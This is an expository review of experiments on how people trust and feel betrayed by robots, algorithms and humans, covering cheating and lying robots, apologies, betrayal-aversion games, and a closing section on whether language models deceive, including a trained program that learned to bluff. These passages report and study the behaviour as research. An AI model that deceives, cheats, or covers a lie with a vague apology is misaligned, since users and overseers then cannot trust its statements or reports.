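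Averaged over everything else, the students' ratings were almost the same whether their partner was the robot or the soldier (p = 0.88). But each group had only 22 people, and the students rated the soldier just 2.7 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 2.2 for the robot. They may have treated both as characters in a game, so this is weak evidence that people treat real robots and real soldiers alike.

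The experiment also leaves the predictive question open. Students liked the partner clearly less after the choice than after the error (η² = 0.35), but their willingness to take the same partner on another mission didn't differ significantly. For the robot, average willingness was 2.5 after the choice and 3.2 after the error. That difference might be real, but a sample of 44 people is too small to tell.

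### Intentions for people, outcomes for machines

Hidalgo and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from a series of experiments on moral judgement that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcomes of their decisions, as Kox and colleagues summarise it. If that is right, a human navigator can excuse a delay by showing that she meant well, while people will judge a navigation app by the delay itself.

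Research on the trolley problem supports the same conclusion. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards fewer people. Participants blamed a human for pulling the lever but a robot for not pulling it. They seem to have expected the robot to minimise deaths but allowed the human to consider other things. Kox and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence.

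The minefield results conflict with this pattern. Both missions had the same outcome, so anyone who judged machines purely by outcomes should have rated the robot the same after either explanation. One possible reason is that the students had followed the robot into danger and had to keep following it, so its priorities mattered to them, while people who read about the trolley robot were judging a decision that didn't affect them.

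Discrimination is a good test case because people care about the motive behind it. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, largely because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. A German online experiment tracked such judgements over time. Its 121 participants, nearly all psychology students, played hiring managers at an insurance company that had told them diversity was one of its goals. In each of 12 rounds, they received a shortlist of six to eight applicants from either a human colleague or an automated system.

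In rounds five to eight, most of the shortlisted applicants were men, although about half the pool were women. Before round nine, a message admitted the imbalance, apologised, and said that the problem had been solved. The shortlists were balanced again from then on.

At the start, participants trusted the colleague more than the system (ηp² = 0.15) and rated the colleague as more able (ηp² = 0.21). But they rated the system higher on integrity (ηp² = 0.10), which the questionnaire measured partly by whether participants thought it made unbiased decisions. The biased rounds then lowered trust and integrity ratings more for the colleague than for the system, and the apology also helped the colleague more.

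Nobody told the participants why the shortlists were full of men, so they had to infer a reason. Prejudice is an obvious explanation when a colleague makes the choices, but people may think first of faulty data when a system does. On this reading, people do respond to the intent they attribute, consistent with the intent-based account, but they attribute less of it to software. They may therefore still see a machine as fair after it discriminates, though they would not see a person that way.

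What participants did with the shortlists looks quite different from what they said.

| Share of shortlists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 (mostly men) | Rounds 9–12 (after the apology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| From the automated system | 69% | 28% | 69% |

These figures seem to favour the performance-based account, because acceptance depended on the quality of the shortlists and hardly at all on who had made them. But accepting a shortlist didn't require much trust. Participants could see the applicants and look up how many women were in the pool, so they could reject a list of men even if they fully trusted whoever compiled it. A better test of reliance would have asked them to accept the next shortlist without seeing it.

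The experimenters also warned half the participants that the colleague or system could make errors. After the system apologised, participants who had received the warning accepted 74 per cent of its shortlists, compared with 62 per cent among those who had not. The warning made little difference for the colleague. Perhaps people think of software as consistent, and so doubt that an apology will change it unless they have already heard that it varies. That would explain why the system's apology had a weaker effect, without referring to motives.

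The results also call for caution because the experimenters excluded 90 of their original 211 participants, including 30 who misremembered whether a person or a machine had advised them. If about one in seven people misremember this during a half-hour task, the difference between a human and an automated adviser may matter less outside the laboratory than it did among the participants who remained.

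### Robots that cheat

People in the hiring experiment had to guess at a motive, but a robot's apparent motive is much clearer when it cheats at a game. In 2010, Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. The game lasted 20 rounds, and for some participants the robot cheated on three of them, according to teaching slides by Hart, one of the researchers (*CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*). In one version, it declared itself the winner of rounds it had lost. In the other, it changed its hand after seeing the human's.

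Compared with people who played against an honest robot, those who played against a cheating one rated the game as less fair and honest, and they seemed to attribute more of a mind to the robot. At least some of them apparently did so because it had cheated, so cheating may create the impression of intent as well as damage trust.

The two kinds of cheating aren't equally good evidence of intent, though. A robot that announces the wrong winner might just be bad at recognising hands. A switch from rock to paper at exactly the right moment is harder to explain as a fault.

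In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) added a human cheat for comparison. They showed people videos of the board game Battleship, in which a player called Kevin was either a man or a small humanoid robot. Each viewer saw Kevin win once honestly and once by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling his opponent's shot a miss. After exclusions, 179 people rated him on 7-point scales.

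| Average rating of Kevin | Man, honest | Man, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Intentionality | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Intelligence | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Cheating greatly reduced trustworthiness (ηp² = 0.71), by about the same amount for the man and the robot. It made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the man slightly less so, perhaps because viewers were surprised that a robot could cheat. Cheating also raised ratings of intentionality more for the man than for the robot, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, it counts against a simple version of the intent-based account, because the robot lost nearly as much trust as the man even though viewers saw less intention in its behavior.

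The trustworthiness score averaged ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness. Anyone who sees a player break a rule will rate that player as less fair, whatever they think about the player's mind. The experiment also had no video in which the robot knocked a ship out of place by accident and the game continued without correction. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much trust the robot lost by cheating and how much by not playing Battleship properly. The viewers also had nothing at stake.

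*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) came closest to the full design. In its money game, a human or robot partner returned the same reduced sum because it performed badly, worked only for its own benefit, or broke a promise for no visible reason. Poor performance lowered ratings of ability the most. Otherwise, the reason made no clear difference to ratings or to how much money people risked. People reacted to each kind of breach in much the same way whether the partner was a human or a robot, though over time they risked more money with the robot. The reason's limited effect is the best evidence here for the performance-based account, but the experiment had only 44 people, about seven for each combination of reason and partner, so it could have missed quite large differences.

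### Three kinds of robot deception

A robot can mislead people without breaking a rule or a promise. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, a robot misrepresents or leaves out something about the world, as when it tells a lie. In superficial state deception, it seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as pain. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has. Danaher thinks people who discover a hidden ability could feel betrayed, and that this might damage their relationship with the robot beyond repair.

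In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people see these distinctions. Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories.

| Type | What the robot does | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
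| Superficial state | Complains to a fellow shop worker that it will be sore tomorrow | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Hidden state | Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday home | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

The type of deception had a large effect on approval (η² = 0.35) and a smaller one on how deceptive people found the robot (η² = 0.06). On average, people approved of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's, although more than half called it deceptive. Most of them offered a justification, usually that the lie spared her pain or prevented harm. So people who call a robot deceptive aren't necessarily accusing it of wrongdoing, and a questionnaire item such as "deceptive" may not measure moral disapproval well.

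Philosophers disagree about whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive anyone. Rosero and colleagues expected ordinary people to be unsure too, but participants answered "not sure" about as often for the robot that complained of soreness as for the other two.

The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. About 79 per cent of those who read about the lie said no, as did about 75 per cent of those who read about the complaint, but only 20 per cent of those who read about the hidden camera. Of the 161 people who read the hidden-camera story, 111 named the owner or manager of the property and only 16 named the programmer or creator. This differs a little from what Rosero and colleagues write in their abstract, that people saw this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot.

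People rated this robot as the most deceptive of the three. The question asked who else was deceptive, so people could name the owner and still consider the robot deceptive. They may think that both deceived the guest. Their answers therefore don't clearly support the view that people use machines to betray others and that the machine is only the means.

The stories differ in too many ways to show that the type of deception caused these results. The lie protects a vulnerable woman, while the filming violates a guest's privacy and mainly benefits someone else. The holiday home's owner also has an obvious reason to install a camera, while nobody in the shop gains much from a robot that pretends to be sore. A fairer test would use the same robot in the same house in every story. The robot could falsely claim that the previous guest had left early, pretend to feel lonely, or conceal its camera,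 with equally serious consequences for the guest each time.

Kneer (2021) asked more directly whether people think a robot can lie. In his experiment with 399 participants, people attributed an intention to deceive to an artificial agent, called its false statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blamed it as much as they blamed a human.

People disagree about this. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 28 per cent of those who read about the sore robot mentioned its programming or said that robots can't deceive. But Kneer's results are strong evidence that people find it meaningful to accuse a machine of lying.

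These findings also seem to conflict with those on discrimination, where people judged machines less harshly than humans. The difference may lie in how much participants had to infer. Someone who decides that a statement was a lie has already decided that the speaker meant to deceive. The partner in the minefield announced its choice, and viewers of the Battleship video watched the robot move its ship. In all three cases, people judged the machine about as harshly as the human. A shortlist full of men doesn't show what caused it, so people may have room for a more innocent explanation when software produced it. The trolley results don't fit this pattern, since pulling a lever is deliberate whoever does it, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

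### Apologies for errors and lies

If the intent-based account is right, an apology should help less after a lie than after an error, because apologizing for a lie means admitting dishonesty. A denial might work better after a lie, provided people believe it. Research on robots hasn't settled this. Kox and colleagues cite some studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials worked better after breaches of integrity, and another study that found the opposite.

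Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, studied whether the effect of an apology depends on how much of a mind people see in the robot. They recruited 400 people online and put 80 in each of five groups. In a simulated warehouse, a robot picked out ten boxes and the participant checked their serial numbers. In four groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake, depending on the group, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better, or said nothing. In the fifth, it made no mistakes.

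Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity for conscious experience, such as fear, pain or joy, and for intentional agency, which includes planning and self-control. People who thought the robot more capable of experience responded better to its apologies. For each extra point on the experience scale, trust changed by 0.44 points more favourably after a mistake and an apology. When the robot said nothing after a mistake, the figure was 0.15, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two figures was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

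Esterwood and Robert conclude that perceived experience also makes denials more effective. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect didn't differ significantly from the effect when the robot was silent. They found no sign that perceived agency made any repair strategy more or less effective.

The result for apologies supports the idea that some people hear them as expressions of regret, even from a robot. "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" doesn't mention future performance, so the performance-based account doesn't explain why the apology would work better on people who think the robot has feelings. But Esterwood and Robert measured these beliefs without trying to change them. People who readily see feelings in robots may differ in other ways, such as being more forgiving of anyone who apologises.

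The lack of an effect for agency is more surprising, because a promise should mean more from a robot that can plan and control itself. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who see a robot as an agent may also hold it more responsible for its mistakes, which would cancel out the benefit. The robot had also only picked up the wrong box, so people had no bad intention to forgive, and their beliefs about its intentions may have made little difference.

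The robot in the denial group did, however, say something false. After bringing the wrong box, it claimed, "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." Participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match. Treating the denial only as a way to repair trust overlooks that it was arguably a second breach, and a more serious one than the error.

Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot's apologies could restore trust after it lied. Participants drove a simulated car to a hospital in an emergency, and a robot assistant warned them to keep their speed down, falsely claiming that there were police ahead. None of the apologies fully restored trust, and the most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to the lie.

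One explanation is that people who heard only "I'm sorry" took the false warning for a mistake, perhaps by a faulty sensor. The apology would then have worked by making a lie look like an error, and the minefield experiment suggests that trust is easier to repair after an error. That would support the intent-based account. It would also give companies an incentive to hide deception, because a machine that admitted it would recover less trust than one that did not.

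Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, tracked trust through a mistake and an apology, using a robot that was physically in the room. A person or a humanlike robot guided participants as they built figures out of blocks. In the second round, the guide's instructions led them to build the wrong figure. The guide then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

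Participants trusted the robot less than the person at first, but their trust fell more when the person made a mistake than when the robot did. After the apology, trust in the robot returned to its original level, while trust in the person didn't quite recover. Guo had expected trust to fall more after the robot's mistake, because earlier researchers had argued that people expect machines to be nearly perfect.

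This was an ordinary mistake, so prejudice or dishonesty can't explain why the person lost more trust than the robot. Perhaps the robot had less trust to lose. The same could be true of overall trust in the hiring experiment, where the system also started lower. But a lower starting point can't explain the integrity ratings in that experiment, because there the system started higher than the colleague and still lost less.

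Guo also found that participants came to see the robot as more benevolent over time, which narrowed the difference between how benevolent they thought the robot and the person were. But after the apology, the gap in their willingness to rely on the two widened again. Someone who measured only whether the robot had regained people's good opinion would have overestimated how willing they were to rely on it.

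### Short stories and scripted robots

Many of these findings come from people who read a story or watched a video. Such studies can show what people think about a robot that films its owner's guests, but not how they would feel if they found its camera in their own bedroom. Rosero and colleagues recognise this problem and, according to Gillham's *Robots that lie* (2024), suggest that researchers follow up such stories with videos or role play. Stories may exaggerate moral reactions because the text directs attention to the misconduct, or understate them because readers lose nothing.

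Experiments with robots have a different problem. Robots usually have no reason to cheat, so researchers sometimes have to invent one. In *Do you still trust me?* (2020), Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues told participants in another money game that their robot behaved in a self-preserving manner, so that it would seem plausible when it returned less than it had promised. People in such an experiment may be reacting to a fictional character the researchers have described. The second navigation app at the start of this section is more realistic, because it has a purpose that somebody might really give an app.

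Participants also spent little time with the machines. The students in the minefield experiment had known their partner for a few minutes before the explosion, and the hiring task took about half an hour. Nguyen's idea that people feel most betrayed by things they have stopped questioning applies to tools they have used for months or years, so none of these experiments could test it. They may therefore underestimate how strongly people react to systems they depend on every day.

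The robots' words came from scripts too. The students in the minefield could hear their partner but couldn't reply, so they couldn't question its explanation. Someone who catches a chatbot in a false statement can keep asking why it said that. The chatbot might say it made a mistake, give a reason, or deny having made the statement, and its answer could determine whether the person sees an error or a lie. An experimenter could test this by having a chatbot make the same false statement to everyone and varying only how it responds when they challenge it.

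## Economic games that measure aversion to betrayal

Many of the people who rated a cheating robot had nothing at stake. Economists have tried to measure how much people mind betrayal by giving them real money and asking how likely another party must be to act decently before they will risk the money.

The usual tool is the trust game. An investor receives some money, say $10, and can send any part of it to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, as *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* explains, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends all $10, the trustee holds $30 and could return $15, leaving both better off. But a trustee who cares only about money will keep all $30, and an investor who expects this will send nothing.

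An investor may send little because he thinks most strangers are selfish, or because he hates the idea of being cheated even though he thinks most are decent. Only the second reason is betrayal aversion, and we can't tell from the amount he sends which reason he has.

### The lowest odds a person will accept

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, separated aversion to betrayal from aversion to risk. They asked players for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take a gamble. For some players the outcome depended on chance, and for others it depended on another person.

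Suppose Ines, like the person in the earlier example, accepts a 50 per cent chance from a lottery but insists on 60 per cent from another party. She can keep $10 or gamble it, ending up with either $20 or nothing. A 50 per cent chance of $20 pays $10 on average, so she accepts a fair bet when a lottery decides. When a stranger decides, she gambles only if at least 60 per cent of the strangers in the room would let her have the $20.

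These payoffs put a price on her ten-point gap. At 60 per cent, Ines finds the gamble exactly as good as the sure $10, so

$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times U_B = 10$$

where $U_B$ is what the bad outcome is worth to her when a person causes it. The answer is −$5. She ends up with nothing whether chance or a stranger is responsible, but the stranger's choice feels to her like a further loss of $5. In general, the lowest acceptable probability is

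$$\text{MAP} = \frac{U_S - U_B}{U_G - U_B}$$

where $U_S$ and $U_G$ are the values of the sure payment and the good outcome. The worse a betrayal feels, the lower $U_B$ is and the higher the odds a person demands.

Players have no reason to exaggerate, because they can't change the true probability. If that probability is at least as high as the number they gave, they play the gamble, and otherwise they get the sure payment. A false answer can only leave them with the option they like less.

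In the real experiment, 145 students chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. The gamble was worth $10 on average when the chance of getting $15 was 28.5 per cent. In the trust version, the trustee got $15 for treating the player well and $22 for treating the player badly.

| Who decided the outcome | Who else was paid | Average lowest acceptable probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
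| Chance | Nobody | 37% | 30% |
| Chance | A second player, who had no choice to make | 32% | 29% |
| The second player | The second player | 54% | 50% |

The middle version accounts for the possibility that people may care what somebody else earns. A player might envy a stranger who receives $22, or be glad for her. The payments in the last two versions were identical, so neither envy nor generosity can easily explain the 22-point gap between them. For someone who valued each dollar equally and whose answers matched the averages, $8 after a betrayal would be worth about $3.50 less than $8 after bad luck.

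Nine of the 31 trustees chose to treat the player well. At that rate, the gamble paid almost exactly $10 on average, so players who refused it lost almost nothing.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Again, people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports a gap of 10 to 20 per cent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

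### Other explanations for the gap

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that something other than a hatred of betrayal might produce their result. Players may dislike giving up control to another person, working out whether strangers are trustworthy, putting a stranger in an awkward position, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness. They respond that in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who take a high wage and then shirk. That behavior does fit a hatred of betrayal better than it fits the other explanations, but it doesn't show how much of the 22 points comes from that hatred.

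A more serious problem is that players who faced a trustee could guess the probability from what they knew of people, while players who faced chance knew only that it was sealed in an envelope. Someone who expected half of all strangers to be decent might treat any lower probability as a loss and refuse it for that reason.

Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) removed this difference in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*. Their 56 students answered for both a person and a lottery, and knew that the lottery's odds matched the real share of trustworthy players in their own group. On average, they demanded odds of 53.5 per cent from a person and 49.4 per cent from the lottery. The gap of 4.1 points is far smaller than the original 22.

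Students varied widely around this average. About 45 per cent demanded better odds from the person than from the lottery, by 24 points on average, while 32 per cent demanded better odds from the lottery, by almost 21 points. The rest treated the two alike. Some of this variation may come from careless answers, since any difference between a student's two answers put them in one group or the other. Some students may also enjoy having their trust rewarded, which a lottery can't offer.

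Another experiment, *What you don't know won't hurt you*, kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied only whether investors could find out they had been betrayed. They invested about a third less when they could find out. Fear of losing money does not easily explain this, because that risk was the same either way.

### Computers that only draw lots

Some of these designs use a computer, which makes them look like tests of trust in machines. Innovations Report's *A Majority Prefers Letting Computers Decide* describes an experiment in which Aimone, Houser and Weber had 30 people in Virginia and 30 in Bonn play for real money. Most preferred to let a computer settle the outcome. Aimone and colleagues report that brain scans implicated the anterior insula, a region that other researchers have linked to unpleasant emotions.

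The computer in this experiment only chose outcomes at random. It had no stake in the game and kept no money, and players used it to avoid learning what a particular person had done to them. Their preference for it shows that they disliked betrayal by people, but not whether they would trust a machine that could gain at their expense.

Brain scans also suggest that people think about such computers differently from how they think about humans. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a study by McCabe and colleagues in which the computer chose at random from a fixed distribution. Generally cooperative players showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other minds, when they faced a human than when they faced the computer.

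Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members returned more money and did better overall. Trustees betrayed investors more often when the investors couldn't find out, perhaps because the trustees knew it would no longer hurt anyone's feelings. A machine has no reluctance to hurt people's feelings unless somebody builds in an equivalent, so a user's aversion to betrayal protects her less against a machine than against a person.

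### Robots and algorithms as trustees

A better test makes the player depend on the machine's decision. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020) did this with three nearly identical trust games. People played against a human, a robot, or a robot whose decision also affected another human. The researchers programmed the robots to return money as people had in earlier games, so a robot was as generous as a human would have been.

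*Trust in humans and robots* (2019), a working paper, reports that people invested similar amounts in humans and robots. Their social emotions, which concern other people (such as gratitude or guilt), differed between the games, but their other emotions did not. The differences depended partly on whether another person gained or lost. Whether people appeared to treat robots and humans alike would therefore have depended on whether one looked only at the money or only at the emotions.

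The similar investment doesn't rule out a special aversion to betrayal by people. Such an aversion should have made players send less to humans, but the amount they sent also depended on how much they expected to get back. If they expected more generosity from humans and also dreaded human betrayal more, the two could have cancelled out. Asking players for the lowest odds they would accept would have separated these effects.

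Wu and colleagues (2016) used a game in which players entrust coins to each other over repeated rounds, and varied whether players believed their partner was a robot or a human. People cooperated at similar rates with both, but came to trust the robots more completely. This would make sense if players learned from experience how reliable their partner was, but still thought that a human, unlike a robot, could betray them. Other explanations are possible.

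Newer work with AI agents suggests the opposite. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on several two-player games played online by 3,552 people. In some, ChatGPT made the decisions for a human partner, who still received the money. When players knew this, they became less trusting, less fair and less cooperative. They did not react this way when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

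Fear of betrayal can't explain all of this, because treating someone less fairly doesn't protect you from them. Players may have resented a partner who left the decision to software, or cared less about a person they no longer seemed to be dealing with. Either way, Dvorak and colleagues' findings rule out any general claim that people will trust a machine more because it has no motives.

### An adviser with something to gain

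The closest test of betrayal aversion towards an algorithm is in *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), a dissertation whose second chapter later appeared as the journal article *Till Tech Do Us Part*. In the experiment, 275 people played 40 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round they could decide how much to invest or hand the decision to an adviser. For each participant, the adviser was either an algorithm or Brandon, a business student who appeared on a video call in professional dress and submitted the same algorithm's recommendations.

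After ten rounds, some players learned that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors. Others learned that it earned money based on how often it invested, and would sometimes intentionally over-invest even when it wasn't confident in the market. Both groups also learned that the adviser's behavior raised their risk and accounted for a small share of past losses. A third group received no warning.

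| Share of the last 30 rounds in which players used the adviser | Brandon | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Warning of accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Warning of self-interested advice | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about self-interest cut use of Brandon's advice by 16 points, while the warning about errors made no difference. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm. Brandon's advice was better than most players' own decisions, so players warned about his motives earned about $2.15 less, or roughly a fifth, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

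Here the players' expected feelings changed along with their behaviour. Those warned about Brandon's motives agreed more strongly that they would feel betrayed if they lost money (by 0.8 points on a five-point scale), with no such increase for the algorithm. A second experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser gave a similar pattern, although the 12-point fall in use of the human adviser was again only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

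This is good evidence for the performance-based account of trust in this kind of software. A defender of the intent-based account could reply that people will mind an algorithm's motives only if they believe it has some. The warning said the algorithm would "intentionally" over-invest, but players may have read that as a figure of speech.

Players also met Brandon but got no introduction to the algorithm. Kormylo suggests that meeting him may have raised both their trust and their fear of betrayal. A human adviser known only by a code number, like the trustees in Boston, would have made a fairer comparison with the algorithm.

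### Safety products that cause the harm they should prevent

People can be bothered by the risk of betrayal by an airbag, even if they don't mind self-interest in an algorithm. Koehler and Gershoff found this in 2003, in research that Aimone and colleagues describe. They asked people to choose between two cars that were identical apart from their airbags. With one airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

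In 10,000 serious crashes, about 200 drivers would die with the first airbag and about 101 with the second, including one killed by the airbag itself. Kormylo reports that only 32.6 per cent of participants chose the second. The others accepted roughly 99 more deaths overall to avoid the one caused by the airbag. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results for smoke alarms and vaccines.

Neither account of trust predicts this. On the performance-based account, people should choose the airbag that saves more lives. On the intent-based account, they should feel betrayed only by something they think has a motive, and it's hard to believe that two-thirds of them thought an airbag had one. Koehler and Gershoff's explanation is that people trust safety products to protect them, even though a product can't promise anything, and feel betrayed when it causes the harm they bought it to prevent. In the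 same research, people thought treason was worse when an army officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did, which suggests that the offence lies partly in violating a protective role. Hawley's idea that commitments can come with a role fits this better than any theory about motives.

Something other than aversion to betrayal may explain these choices. People handle tiny probabilities badly, and may have given 0.01 per cent almost as much weight as 1 per cent. They may also have concluded that an airbag that sometimes kills is badly made, and doubted that it halves the risk. In that case they were still judging the airbag's performance, but not by the numbers they had been given.

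A follow-up by Koehler and Gershoff, *Safety First?*, tested what weakens the effect. More people chose the safer product when they saw the risks displayed visually, which supports the idea that some had misread the numbers. More people also chose it when the product came with positive images, when they were choosing for someone else, and when the betrayal was a failure to act rather than an act of harm. Misreading the numbers should affect choices for others as much as choices for oneself, so emotion probably plays a part too.

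Emotion needn't make the choice irrational. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accepted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people often rely on moral rules of thumb, but defended their reluctance to risk betrayal. Someone who would dread the airbag on every drive has a reason to avoid it, though 99 more deaths in 10,000 crashes is a lot to accept for peace of mind.

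The airbag and investment algorithm studies seem to give opposite results. Kormylo suggests that physical safety may explain the difference. It may also matter that the airbag harms the person it is meant to protect, whereas an algorithm that invests too readily is still doing its job and may even make the player money. Another possible reason is that the airbag study involved no real purchases, while the investors played for cash.

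### Whether apparent agency makes betrayal cost more

Vanneste and Puranam's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, in INSEAD Knowledge, summarises their theory of why some machines might provoke betrayal aversion and others might not. The key variable is perceived agency, or how far a system appears to think, plan and act for itself.

They claim that people's trust depends on a system's designer when the system seems to have little agency, and comes to depend on the system itself as its apparent agency grows. They write that "the more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." They also claim that people expect a betrayal to hurt them more psychologically when the system seems to have more agency. Giving a navigation app a name and a warm voice could therefore make it seem more capable and better disposed towards the driver, but also make her less willing to rely on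 it.

This could happen to Ines. If she thinks of an app as a mere device, she needs a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome, so she uses the app if she estimates the chance at 55 per cent. A friendly voice might raise her estimate to 58 per cent. But if the voice also makes a betrayal feel $5 worse, she needs a 60 per cent chance and stops using the app, even though her estimate has risen.

Kormylo's results fit the theory at the two ends of the scale, since people feared betrayal by a human but not by an algorithm. Alarcon and colleagues' money game also fits, since people came to risk more with a robot than with a person. Schniter and colleagues' results fit less well, because a humanlike difference in emotion did not visibly change investment. The airbag is a problem for the theory because it has almost no agency. Vanneste and Puranam could say that agency is only one source of betrayal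 costs, but then low agency would not guarantee their absence.

None of these experiments tests the central claim, because none varied apparent agency while keeping the machine and its odds the same. Researchers could do this with an existing method, by giving everyone the same automated trustee, describing it to some as a fixed program and to others as a system that plans for itself, and asking both groups for the lowest odds they would accept. They would also have to ask how often people expected it to let them down, because the description might change that too.

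### What a machine would do with the money

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, a trustee who betrays the player keeps $22 instead of $15, and the temptation of the extra $7 makes her choice a betrayal. A robot in her place can't spend either sum. Players who understand this have no obvious reason to think the robot cheated them for gain, and may see its choice as the result of an arbitrary rule, like the outcome of a lottery.

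Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the money to a person. Dvorak and colleagues paid the person for whom ChatGPT decided, and Schniter and colleagues included a version in which a human was affected. But a player who then feels cheated may blame the human who profits. Kormylo warned players about an algorithm "designed to earn revenue" but didn't specify who would receive it, so players could imagine that the revenue went to a greedy company, the experimenter or nobody in particular.

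"Betrayal" is also a strong word for what happens between strangers in these games. The trustee has made no promise, and the instructions in Boston called her choices "option 1" and "option 2". Baier would probably have considered a stranger's refusal to share much less serious than a friend's breaking a confidence. If people pay to avoid this mild breach, they might pay more to avoid a serious one by an assistant that has handled their letters for years, but a half-hour game with a new partner can't test this.

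Players may also be thinking about the programmer throughout the game. Someone decided how often the robot would return the money, and in a laboratory that was usually the person running the session. A player who sends the robot little may be wary of the robot, or may suspect that a psychologist has rigged it to see how she reacts, and the amount alone doesn't show which. Some of the people who rated a robot's honesty for Chita-Tegmark and colleagues based their answers on its programmer, which the researchers learned only by asking them to explain.

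## Tests of whether AI systems deceive

The experimenters set the share of the money that the robots in these games returned. Developers don't set a large language model's answers this way. They train the model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a huge amount of text, reward answers and finished tasks that score well, and then test it to find out what habits it has picked up. The older literature on automation could fairly treat a pump as "motiveless" because a pump gains nothing from a false reading, but a language model may have learned to produce falsehoods because they were rewarded. Whether that makes it deceptive depends on what deception requires.

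### Intentional and functional deception

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of deception. In intentional deception, the sender of a signal aims to give the receiver a false belief. In functional deception, the signal produces false beliefs and persists because it does so, whatever the sender intends. Some fireflies, for example, copy the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. A firefly presumably has no view about what the males believe, but the flash has survived because it misleads them. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) likewise define deceptive states as those whose function is to misinform.

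Many AI researchers prefer a functional definition of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intent because researchers still don't know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* also requires a deceptive signal to benefit its sender, so a false statement that doesn't benefit the system is only an error. It's hard to say what benefits a chatbot, but reward in training is a reasonable candidate because it determines which behaviors the model keeps.

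Ward and colleagues (2023) defined intention itself in terms of behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. It concerns two agents, $S$ and $T$, and a proposition $\phi$. $S$ has deceived $T$ about $\phi$ when

1. $S$ brought about $T$'s decision on purpose,
2. $T$ believes $\phi$ although it is false, and
3. $S$ itself doesn't believe $\phi$.

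An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be willing to change its policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. $S$ holds a position and is strong 90 per cent of the time. $T$ wants to attack only if $S$ is weak, but can see only whether $S$ defends or retreats. $S$ gets two points for avoiding an attack and one for defending when strong or retreating when weak. $T$ attacks whenever $S$ retreats. A weak $S$ therefore gets one point if it retreats and two if it defends, because $T$ then takes it to be strong and doesn't attack.

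This bluff meets all three conditions. $T$ falsely believes that $S$ is strong. $S$ intends to prevent the attack, because if $T$ were certain not to attack, a weak $S$ would do better to retreat and collect all three points. And $S$ doesn't believe it is strong, in the sense defined, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple program on the game without safeguards, it learned to bluff without being instructed to deceive.

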